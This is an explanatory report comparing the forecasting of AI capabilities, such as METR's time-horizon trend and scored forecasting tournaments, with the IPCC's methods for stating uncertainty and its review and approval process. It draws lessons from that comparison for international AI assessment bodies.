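METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If d is the doubling time in months, then:

horizon after t months = current horizon × 2^(t/d)

| Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
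| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November figure is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They also found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Later results allow a rough check of the original trend. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken them to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what Kinniment and colleagues measured. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time of the longer trend, and even doubling every 162 days would have produced only about 14 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks have changed, but the original trend was clearly too slow.

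Hausfather and colleagues could trace much of Hansen's error to particular gases. Nobody can do the same for METR's trend, because it plots capability only against time. Companies may have spent more on training, found better methods, or gotten more capability for each dollar. Separating these explanations would require plotting capability against training compute and the other inputs, and companies publish few of those figures.

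Planning depends heavily on which doubling time is assumed. Starting from 27 hours, models' horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about nine months if they doubled every 3.6 months, but would take a year and a half at the original pace.

### Error bars

The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it takes 13 months to go from the low end of that interval to the high end. The model had solved nearly every task in the test, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable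 with those tasks, and it has since added longer ones.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had hired stronger engineers for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it.

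The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged and corrected its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Part of the acceleration between the first two rows of the table therefore came from the change in tasks.

Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each unit means the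 same amount.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, unstated knowledge and results that are hard to grade. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project would need less time.

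In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents did on the company's own research. Without help, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That suggests a horizon of a few hours, far below the 27 hours METR measured that month. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

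The technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates of AI's time horizon, here the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time. The horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam inferred the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on a different index, and an 80 percent standard is hard to meet on real work. If a quarter of the tasks in a company's records were impossible or badly described, no system could reach 80 percent at any length. But even a tenfold gap would matter to a regulator who took a 27-hour horizon to mean that AI could replace three days of an engineer's work.

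METR's November update included less tidy tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is much harder to do for choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on these tasks may just come later than progress on checkable ones.

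### How forecasters have scored

Human forecasters can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a planned data centre or a new training method, but they have mostly underestimated progress in the AI forecasts that researchers have scored.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. They expected the best model to answer about 13 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by June 2022, but it answered 50 percent. They slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering.

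The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025, and the experts on AI gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. On this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent.

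Events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although the four tests were related and one advance in training could have surprised forecasters on all of them. Familiarity with AI seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill did.

Even people who follow AI closely have had trouble judging its progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, after a noisy estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) was calling her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the measured horizon was 27 hours,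 so her original forecast had been fairly good, although this measurement used different tasks.

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, partly because reading scans is only one of their duties.

### A trend with no physical law behind it

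Carbon dioxide absorbed heat the same way in 2017 as in 1988, so Hansen's model could be useful even though he misjudged emissions. By contrast, no known law makes AI time horizons double. Nguyen and Fithian note that people compare METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the air. The Keeling Curve plots direct measurements of a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks used.

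Such trends can change speed without warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data from 13 OpenAI models on how well each predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. Their prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in January would have expected about a seventh of the progress that followed. Thirteen models are few for estimating two rates, but the change is large enough to take seriously.

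A trend can also slow down. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but warned that shortages of energy and good data might limit growth, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). METR prefers an exponential curve because it has found no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one, so past data cannot show where growth would level off.

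Agreement among AI forecasts should not reassure a regulator much, because many of them, including those behind *AI 2027*, draw on METR's data. The same is true of agreement among climate models that share the same code for clouds.

### From capability to harm

Even an accurate capability forecast would not tell a government how many people AI will hurt. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that capabilities are sources of risk and "not risks in themselves". Whether a capability causes harm depends on who wants to use it, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. One of the methods they review breaks the harm into three parts:

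expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose an attack has five steps and an unskilled attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each, so about 3 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance to 90 percent on the first four steps but does not help with the fifth, 33 percent succeed. Now suppose the fifth step is laboratory work that only 2 percent of attackers can manage. The same help from AI raises the success rate from about 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent. AI makes success about ten times as likely in both cases, but the second attack still almost always fails. A test of the model's abilities on the first four steps would give the same result in both cases.

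This calculation assumes, as most current risk models do, that each step is independent of the others. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software is probably also good at exploiting them. Estimating these dependencies is laborious because a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs to consider.

Checking such a model against events is harder still. Public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped an attacker, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will also lose their comparison group of attacks made without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may then be able to measure AI's contribution only by comparing how well volunteers do with and without it. Such studies can measure the chance of success,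 which is one part of the formula, but not how many people will try.

Climate science has a similar gap. The 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were about temperature, and their success is little evidence that projections of crop losses or deaths are accurate. But climate scientists have at least tested the link from emissions to warming, while AI researchers still lack a comparable test of the link from inputs to capability.

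A good record of predicting AI capabilities also doesn't show whose estimates of harm to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the typical AI expert put it at about 3 percent. When the institute scored the near-term questions three years later, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was.

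## Stating uncertainty so that it can be used and checked

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave numerical probabilities of human extinction, so anyone could see that experts and superforecasters differed about sevenfold. Official assessments more often use words such as "may" and "likely". A minister who reads that something may happen cannot tell whether to prepare for it, and nobody can show afterwards that the statement was wrong. Since 2000 the IPCC has tried to solve this by giving its terms for uncertainty fixed meanings.

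### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's current method dates from 2010, when Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues wrote the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. IPCC authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high.

They then combine the two judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is and is not expressed as a number. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they assign no confidence level and report only the two ratings.

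Authors add a likelihood only if they can defend a probability, using statistics, model results or a formal survey of experts. Their confidence should also be high or very high. Each likelihood term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
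| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"About as likely as not" means that the evidence points to a probability around 50%. Authors are not allowed to use it to mean that they don't know.

Each rating also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how the authors reached it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

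The IPCC's 2013 report applied this method to the cause of global warming. The evidence was robust because temperature records, ocean measurements, the pattern of warming and basic physics all pointed the same way, and agreement was high. The authors could therefore give a probability. The world had warmed by roughly 0.65°C between 1951 and 2010, and they estimated that people had caused about 0.7°C, with a likely range of 0.6 to 0.8°C. (The human share can exceed the total because natural influences may have cooled the planet slightly.)

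The finding was that people had caused more than half of the warming, or more than about 0.33°C. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.1°C, so 0.33°C is more than three standard deviations below the estimate. The chance that people caused less than half would then be under one in a thousand, which would justify "virtually certain". The finding was instead rated "extremely likely", a more cautious term that left room for errors the calculation did not capture.

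The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 and "very likely" in 2007 that humans were the main cause of warming. In 2021 it stated without using its likelihood scale that it was "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. Its guidance allows this when the evidence is overwhelming.

### What readers understand

In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), the psychologist David Budescu describes a test of these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors intended. One group could consult the IPCC's table of terms, and a second group saw the probability range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

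In every country studied, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 percent than intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. That leaves about a 30 percent chance that the outcome won't happen, when the IPCC meant at most 10 percent.

| Term | Estimates within the IPCC's range, table only | Estimates within the range, numbers beside the term |
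|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Printing the numbers roughly doubled correct readings of the two extreme terms, but most people who saw "greater than 90%" still gave an estimate of 90% or lower. Some may have given their own view of the climate instead of the authors'.

A separate table of definitions helps little because few people look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that Budescu's participants opened their table only about one time in eight. In their own experiment, 924 people read sentences from American intelligence reports. Agreement with the intended meaning averaged 32 percent with no numbers and 66 percent with numbers in brackets. A link to a table, or numbers that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less.

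Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, this would have raised the share of correct readings from 26 percent to around 40 percent. Printing the numbers achieved about the same gain in the main study without changing what "very likely" means from one report to the next.

Some terms for small probabilities cause another problem: they can suggest that scientists disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, people took both to mean a chance of roughly 20 percent, but 48 percent thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also draws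 attention to reasons why something will not happen, which is unhelpful when describing a disaster worth preparing for. A numerical range of 10–33 percent avoided the problem.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials often worry that people will stop trusting an agency that admits it is unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people.

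In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 for the single number, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague statement.

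Across the four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and barely affected trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. One experiment was about migration, a more divisive subject, and people's views on migration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty.

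The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Its 1,531 participants each saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% did not measurably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

These results concern present facts, and a projection of AI risk is far less certain than an unemployment rate. But van der Bles and colleagues also tested a very wide range, a fall in unemployment of 116,000 that could have been anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust did not fall significantly when readers saw the central estimate with both ends of the range, but it did when they saw the range alone or the estimate followed by "±99,000". An unsure agency should therefore state its best estimate and both ends of the range, and avoid general remarks about uncertainty.

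### When the two scales overlap

Before 2010, the IPCC defined "very high confidence" as at least a nine in ten chance of being correct and "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. Few readers could have told the two terms apart. The 2010 revision removed the numbers from the confidence scale. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) lists a clearer distinction between confidence and likelihood as one of its goals.

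IPCC authors have also been confused by the confidence and likelihood scales. Some treat them as interchangeable, while others use confidence to rate the quality of a likelihood estimate. In 2021 the IPCC gave "likely" ranges for sea level rise with only medium confidence, although the guidance calls for high confidence before authors state a likelihood. A harbour engineer using those ranges would have to work out what medium confidence in a two-thirds chance means.

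Even the likelihood terms do not always describe the same kind of probability. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would give the right answer, and others with Bayesian statistics, which concern how strongly the evidence supports a claim. He concludes that a likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under some scoring method. Anyone who uses an IPCC likelihood directly in a cost-benefit calculation is therefore assuming more than the IPCC has established.

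But merging the scales would lose information. Heads on a fair coin toss and a win for one of two unfamiliar boxers may both get a 50 percent estimate, but only the boxing estimate should change much after a minute of watching. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, the journalism researcher James Painter argues that readers need both scales, especially for unlikely events with severe effects.

### Ice sheets and the least-drama thesis

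The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the models could not simulate this well, so the projection included ice flow at its recent rate and left out any rapid acceleration. The report stated that larger rises were possible and that an upper bound could not be given.

This was in the spirit of the later guidance, since the IPCC declined to give a number it could not defend. But people quoted the figure of 59 centimetres without the warning. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk. A planner who adds up the published contributions in effect counts a missing one as zero. In 2013, after ice models had improved, the IPCC projected 26 to 82 centimetres for the late twenty-first century.

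Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues used the ice sheets as a leading example in a 2013 article, *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They argued that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change because they value restraint and scepticism, and because they expect harsher criticism for a false alarm than for excessive caution.

The evidence for a general bias is mixed. Hausfather and colleagues checked old temperature projections, and four of the seven that missed were too high. The 2007 report also wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and many researchers presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. The thesis fits best where a poorly understood process is left out.

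The likelihood scale makes such caution hard to detect. Suppose an assessment body calls 30 independent outcomes "likely". If only ten happen, the body was clearly overconfident, but if all 30 happen, the result still fits its definition, because "likely" covers everything up to 100 percent. If the term stopped at 90 percent, the chance of all 30 happening would be at most about 4 percent, and readers could conclude that the body was understating its findings.

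### Severe outcomes with no known likelihood

Ice sheets are a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. In 2021 the IPCC projected that, under very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. Because of the uncertainty about ice sheets, it added a separate, low-confidence statement that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

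Engineers can use the second statement even without a probability. A city might build a barrier for 1 metre of sea-level rise, with foundations strong enough to support a higher barrier later. Engineers might have to design a nuclear power station for 2 metres from the start, because it cannot easily be moved or raised. The emissions path behind both figures is now implausible, so planners also need an equivalent figure for a lower path.

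"Cannot be ruled out" is a weak standard because it applies to almost anything. The ice sheet case meets a higher standard because the IPCC gave a size, a date and a physical mechanism, the collapse of floating ice shelves and the ice cliffs behind them. Scientists can watch for the early stages of that collapse. An AI assessment could do the same for a sudden acceleration of AI research by stating how fast progress might become, what would cause it and which measurements would change first.

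### How AI assessments express uncertainty

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues separate risks with strong evidence, such as AI-generated media, from those that rest on laboratory studies and theory. They also list gaps in the evidence and often explain both positions where experts disagree.

The summary's probability words are less useful. It states that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but gives no number or date. It also calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate dramatically. A finance ministry cannot tell from this whether the chance of dramatic acceleration is 2 percent or 40 percent.

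The report does give numbers on one question. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Reporting these estimates is more useful than saying that experts disagree, because it identifies an observation that would bring the two groups closer together.

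Numbers also let readers find mistakes that a phrase like "substantial gains" would hide. Bengio and colleagues write that better methods may be cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of two to six each year, and that at the upper end, models could need 10 to 100 times less by 2030. But a sixfold reduction each year for four years comes to about 1,300 times. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over the same period implies a yearly factor of only 1.8 to 3.2.

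The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It describes its July report as a "broad consensus" among its 40 members and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this which points a member rejected. The panel also warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two.

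The panel's treatment of jobs would benefit from the IPCC's ratings. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw employment fall by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on jobs. That may be right, but differences in the workers studied or in the methods could also explain the contrast. A labour minister who read "medium evidence, low agreement" would know that the question is still open.

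### An AI claim in the IPCC's form

Bengio and colleagues report that AI could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and that the length of tasks it could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. They write that if the trend continued, AI could complete projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade.

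The arithmetic is correct. From 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the length would reach about five hours after two years and 58 hours, or about seven working days, after four. But the sentence combines several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The ratings below are one possible judgement of the evidence available in February 2026, when the report came out.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What authors could state |
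|---|---|---|---|
| The length of test tasks doubled about every seven months | Medium | High | High confidence |
| It will grow at least as fast until the end of 2027 | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
| It will grow at least as fast until 2030 | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |
| AI will complete ordinary workplace projects of the same length | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |

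The evidence for the first claim is not robust because it rests mainly on tasks from one organisation, METR, which had timed people on few of the longest ones. A second group would need to find a similar trend with its own tasks. For the next two claims, researchers would need companies' data on computing power and methods to explain why the trend exists and what could end it. The fourth claim requires trials in which AI agents attempt real projects and the people who commissioned the work judge the results.

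None of the predictions would qualify for a likelihood under the IPCC's rules, which require high confidence first. That is a drawback for AI, where the outcome may be known before confidence becomes high. METR's main measure has since grown faster than the old trend, so the second claim has held up so far. If the report had given that claim a 70 percent chance, readers could now begin to score its forecasts, but they can't score a claim that only says "could". AI assessments should therefore relax the IPCC's rule for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, and print the confidence level beside the probability.

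### Probabilities for events without precedent

Many researchers would refuse to go further and give a probability for an AI catastrophe. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. An AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty. Any probability given for it is an opinion, but it can look like a measurement in a table. People also tend to drop a number's caveats as they repeat it, as they did with the 59 centimetres.

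Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, a figure that had little basis and made the shuttle seem safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

But Feynman also found working engineers who put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If both groups had called an accident "very unlikely", both would have been correct by the IPCC's definition, and nobody would have seen that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Because the groups gave numbers, outsiders could see where to ask questions, even though a single accident was too little data for a reliable rate.

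Refusing to give numbers also doesn't stop readers from supplying their own, as the experiments on "very likely" showed. A better reply to Knight's distinction is to publish numbers in a form that nobody can mistake for a measurement. An average is the wrong form because it can be a number that no one on the panel believes. If half of a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half at 30 percent, the average is 15.5 percent.

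The UN panel's 40 members could each write down an estimate before discussing it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise, and publish all 40 with their reasons. They could add estimates for events that would come before a catastrophe, such as the first large cyberattack that an AI system carries out without human direction. Accuracy on these earlier events would show which members understood how the technology was developing, and governments could see whose estimates changed when the evidence did. Such accuracy would not prove that a member was right about catastrophe, since there was no clear link between the two in the 2022 tournament.

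## Bodies that assess the science for governments

Ministers don't have time to read all the research on climate change. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physics of the climate cites more than 14,000 publications, some of which contradict one another. Governments therefore rely on assessment bodies, which review existing research and state what experts know, what they dispute and how sure they are. These bodies do not run experiments or make rules. They are useful only if governments with opposing interests accept their assessments. Such governments have accepted the IPCC's for long enough that people who want a similar body for AI usually use it as their starting point.

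### From scoping to approval

The IPCC's 195 member governments meet about twice a year and decide by consensus. Its secretariat in Geneva has only 15 staff, and its report authors are unpaid. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes describes how the IPCC produces a report, for people planning a similar body on drug-resistant infections.

The 2021 physics report took just over four years. Experts met in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. The bureau, a group of experts whom governments elect to lead each cycle, selected nominees for their expertise while balancing regions and sexes. The report eventually had 234 authors. Two people lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

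The authors wrote a first draft for other experts to review in 2019, and a second for experts and governments in 2020. Reviewers sent 78,007 comments. The authors had to answer them in writing, and review editors checked that they had dealt with the substance of the comments. The IPCC later published the comments and answers, so readers can check how the authors responded to an objection.

The last step was a two-week session in July and August 2021, in which government delegates went through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence passed only when no delegation objected. The authors took part and could refuse any wording their chapters did not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

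The 195 delegations must reach consensus on each sentence. Most findings survive in some form because delegations usually bargain over the wording instead of blocking it. If each delegation had a 1 percent chance of blocking a given sentence, independently of the others, the sentence would survive only 14 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 195).

### Does approval bind governments or weaken the science?

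Delegates who have agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of campaigners. Ministries also have to study the science to review the drafts, and Hughes reports that this gives officials a sense of owning the result. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks on the 1992 climate convention, credited the IPCC with educating government officials and so making the convention's signing possible.

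Approving a summary commits a government to its wording but not to any action. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report they had requested on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. At the same conference, the European Union and its allies used the report's findings to win stricter rules on how countries account for their emissions.

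Governments can also use approval to soften or remove text. At the 1995 session in Madrid, delegates argued at length before changing the draft's description of the human influence on the climate from "appreciable" to "discernible". Observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, conferring with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, which seemed to be slowing the meeting. The IPCC afterwards stopped outside organisations from speaking during approval.

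When governments edited another summary in 2014, they deleted figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. They also cut about three quarters of the text on international agreements, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized. Stavins suggested renaming the document a summary *by* policymakers.

Cuts like these matter because few officials read beyond the summary, although the deleted material stayed in the full report. Because the authors can refuse wording, a government can remove a true sentence much more easily than it can insert a false one. A reader can therefore put a lot of trust in what an approved summary states, but can't infer much from what it omits.

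### A wrong date and a thousand emails

The claim in the 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 came from a report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which was based on one scientist's remarks. Two reviewers, one of them the Japanese government, had queried the passage, but the IPCC's authors left the date in. The same volume stated that 55 percent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the correct figure is 26 percent. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong number.

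Neither mistake affected the main findings, and the glacier date did not appear in the summary that governments approved. The IPCC's response did more damage than the mistakes themselves. Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had called an Indian government study that contradicted the glacier claim "voodoo science", and the IPCC did not admit the error until January 2010.

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, hackers published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director wrote about keeping two papers out of the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both papers appeared in it anyway, which suggests that one author could not override the panel's procedure. British inquiries found no fabricated data, but one criticised the scientists for a persistent lack of openness.

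In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC. In its report that August, the council praised the panel as a "significant social innovation" but found that its management had not kept pace with its importance. Outsiders could not tell how the panel chose authors, it had no proper plan for communicating with the public, and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings of the member governments.

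In response, the IPCC created an executive committee to handle urgent matters, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and set out a procedure for correcting errors. It also tightened its rules on unpublished sources and on stating uncertainty. No mistake in its later reports has done comparable harm. This is modest evidence that the reforms worked, because authors who had lived through 2010 would have been more careful anyway.

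### Participation, pace and the American exit

Poorer countries' share of the authors has grown faster than their influence. It rose from 37 percent in the fifth assessment cycle to 44 percent in the sixth, and a trust fund pays for these authors' travel. But Hughes found that standing within a chapter team depends on an author's publications and institution, and that some authors lack journal subscriptions or a reliable internet connection. Historically, nearly all the technical support for each report was based in the richer co-chair's country, so that country's experts and research networks tended to dominate. There is also less published research on some of the most vulnerable regions, so even a balanced team would have less to assess on those regions.

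Long sessions make the imbalance worse. The March 2023 session that approved the sixth cycle's final synthesis overran by two days, and many delegates from developing countries had to leave before it ended.

A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The long reviews make the reports hard to fault, but governments now disagree about the pace. The European Union and many small island states want the seventh cycle's main reports by 2028, when countries next review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. India, China, Saudi Arabia and others reply that a rushed timetable would leave researchers in developing countries too little time to publish and comment. The barriers Hughes describes lend that argument some support. The argument also suits oil exporters, who are not harmed if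 the reports come out after the negotiations. The dispute helps explain the series of failed meetings that Carbon Brief counted.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The break had begun in February 2025, when the administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in China and NASA ended the contract for the support staff behind the report on cutting emissions. One government could end that support because the IPCC relies on the richer of the two co-chairs' countries to pay for the staff. American scientists can still become IPCC authors because observer organisations may nominate them, as a group of American universities has done.

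For more than three decades, the United States joined other governments in approving the IPCC's summaries. This made it awkward for the country to dispute the findings, but it still left the IPCC.

### Two assessments of AI

Governments set up two international assessments of AI between 2023 and 2025. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU commissioned the International AI Safety Report. In September 2024, a group of UN advisers called for a panel modelled on the IPCC, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025.

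| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Selection | Governments and observers nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses | Britain appointed the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
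| Role of governments | Approve the outline and the summary | Comment on drafts | No approval of findings |
| Speed | Six to seven years | About a year, with short updates | Annual, with briefs in between |
| Company data | Rarely essential | Published sources | Existing research and what companies disclose |

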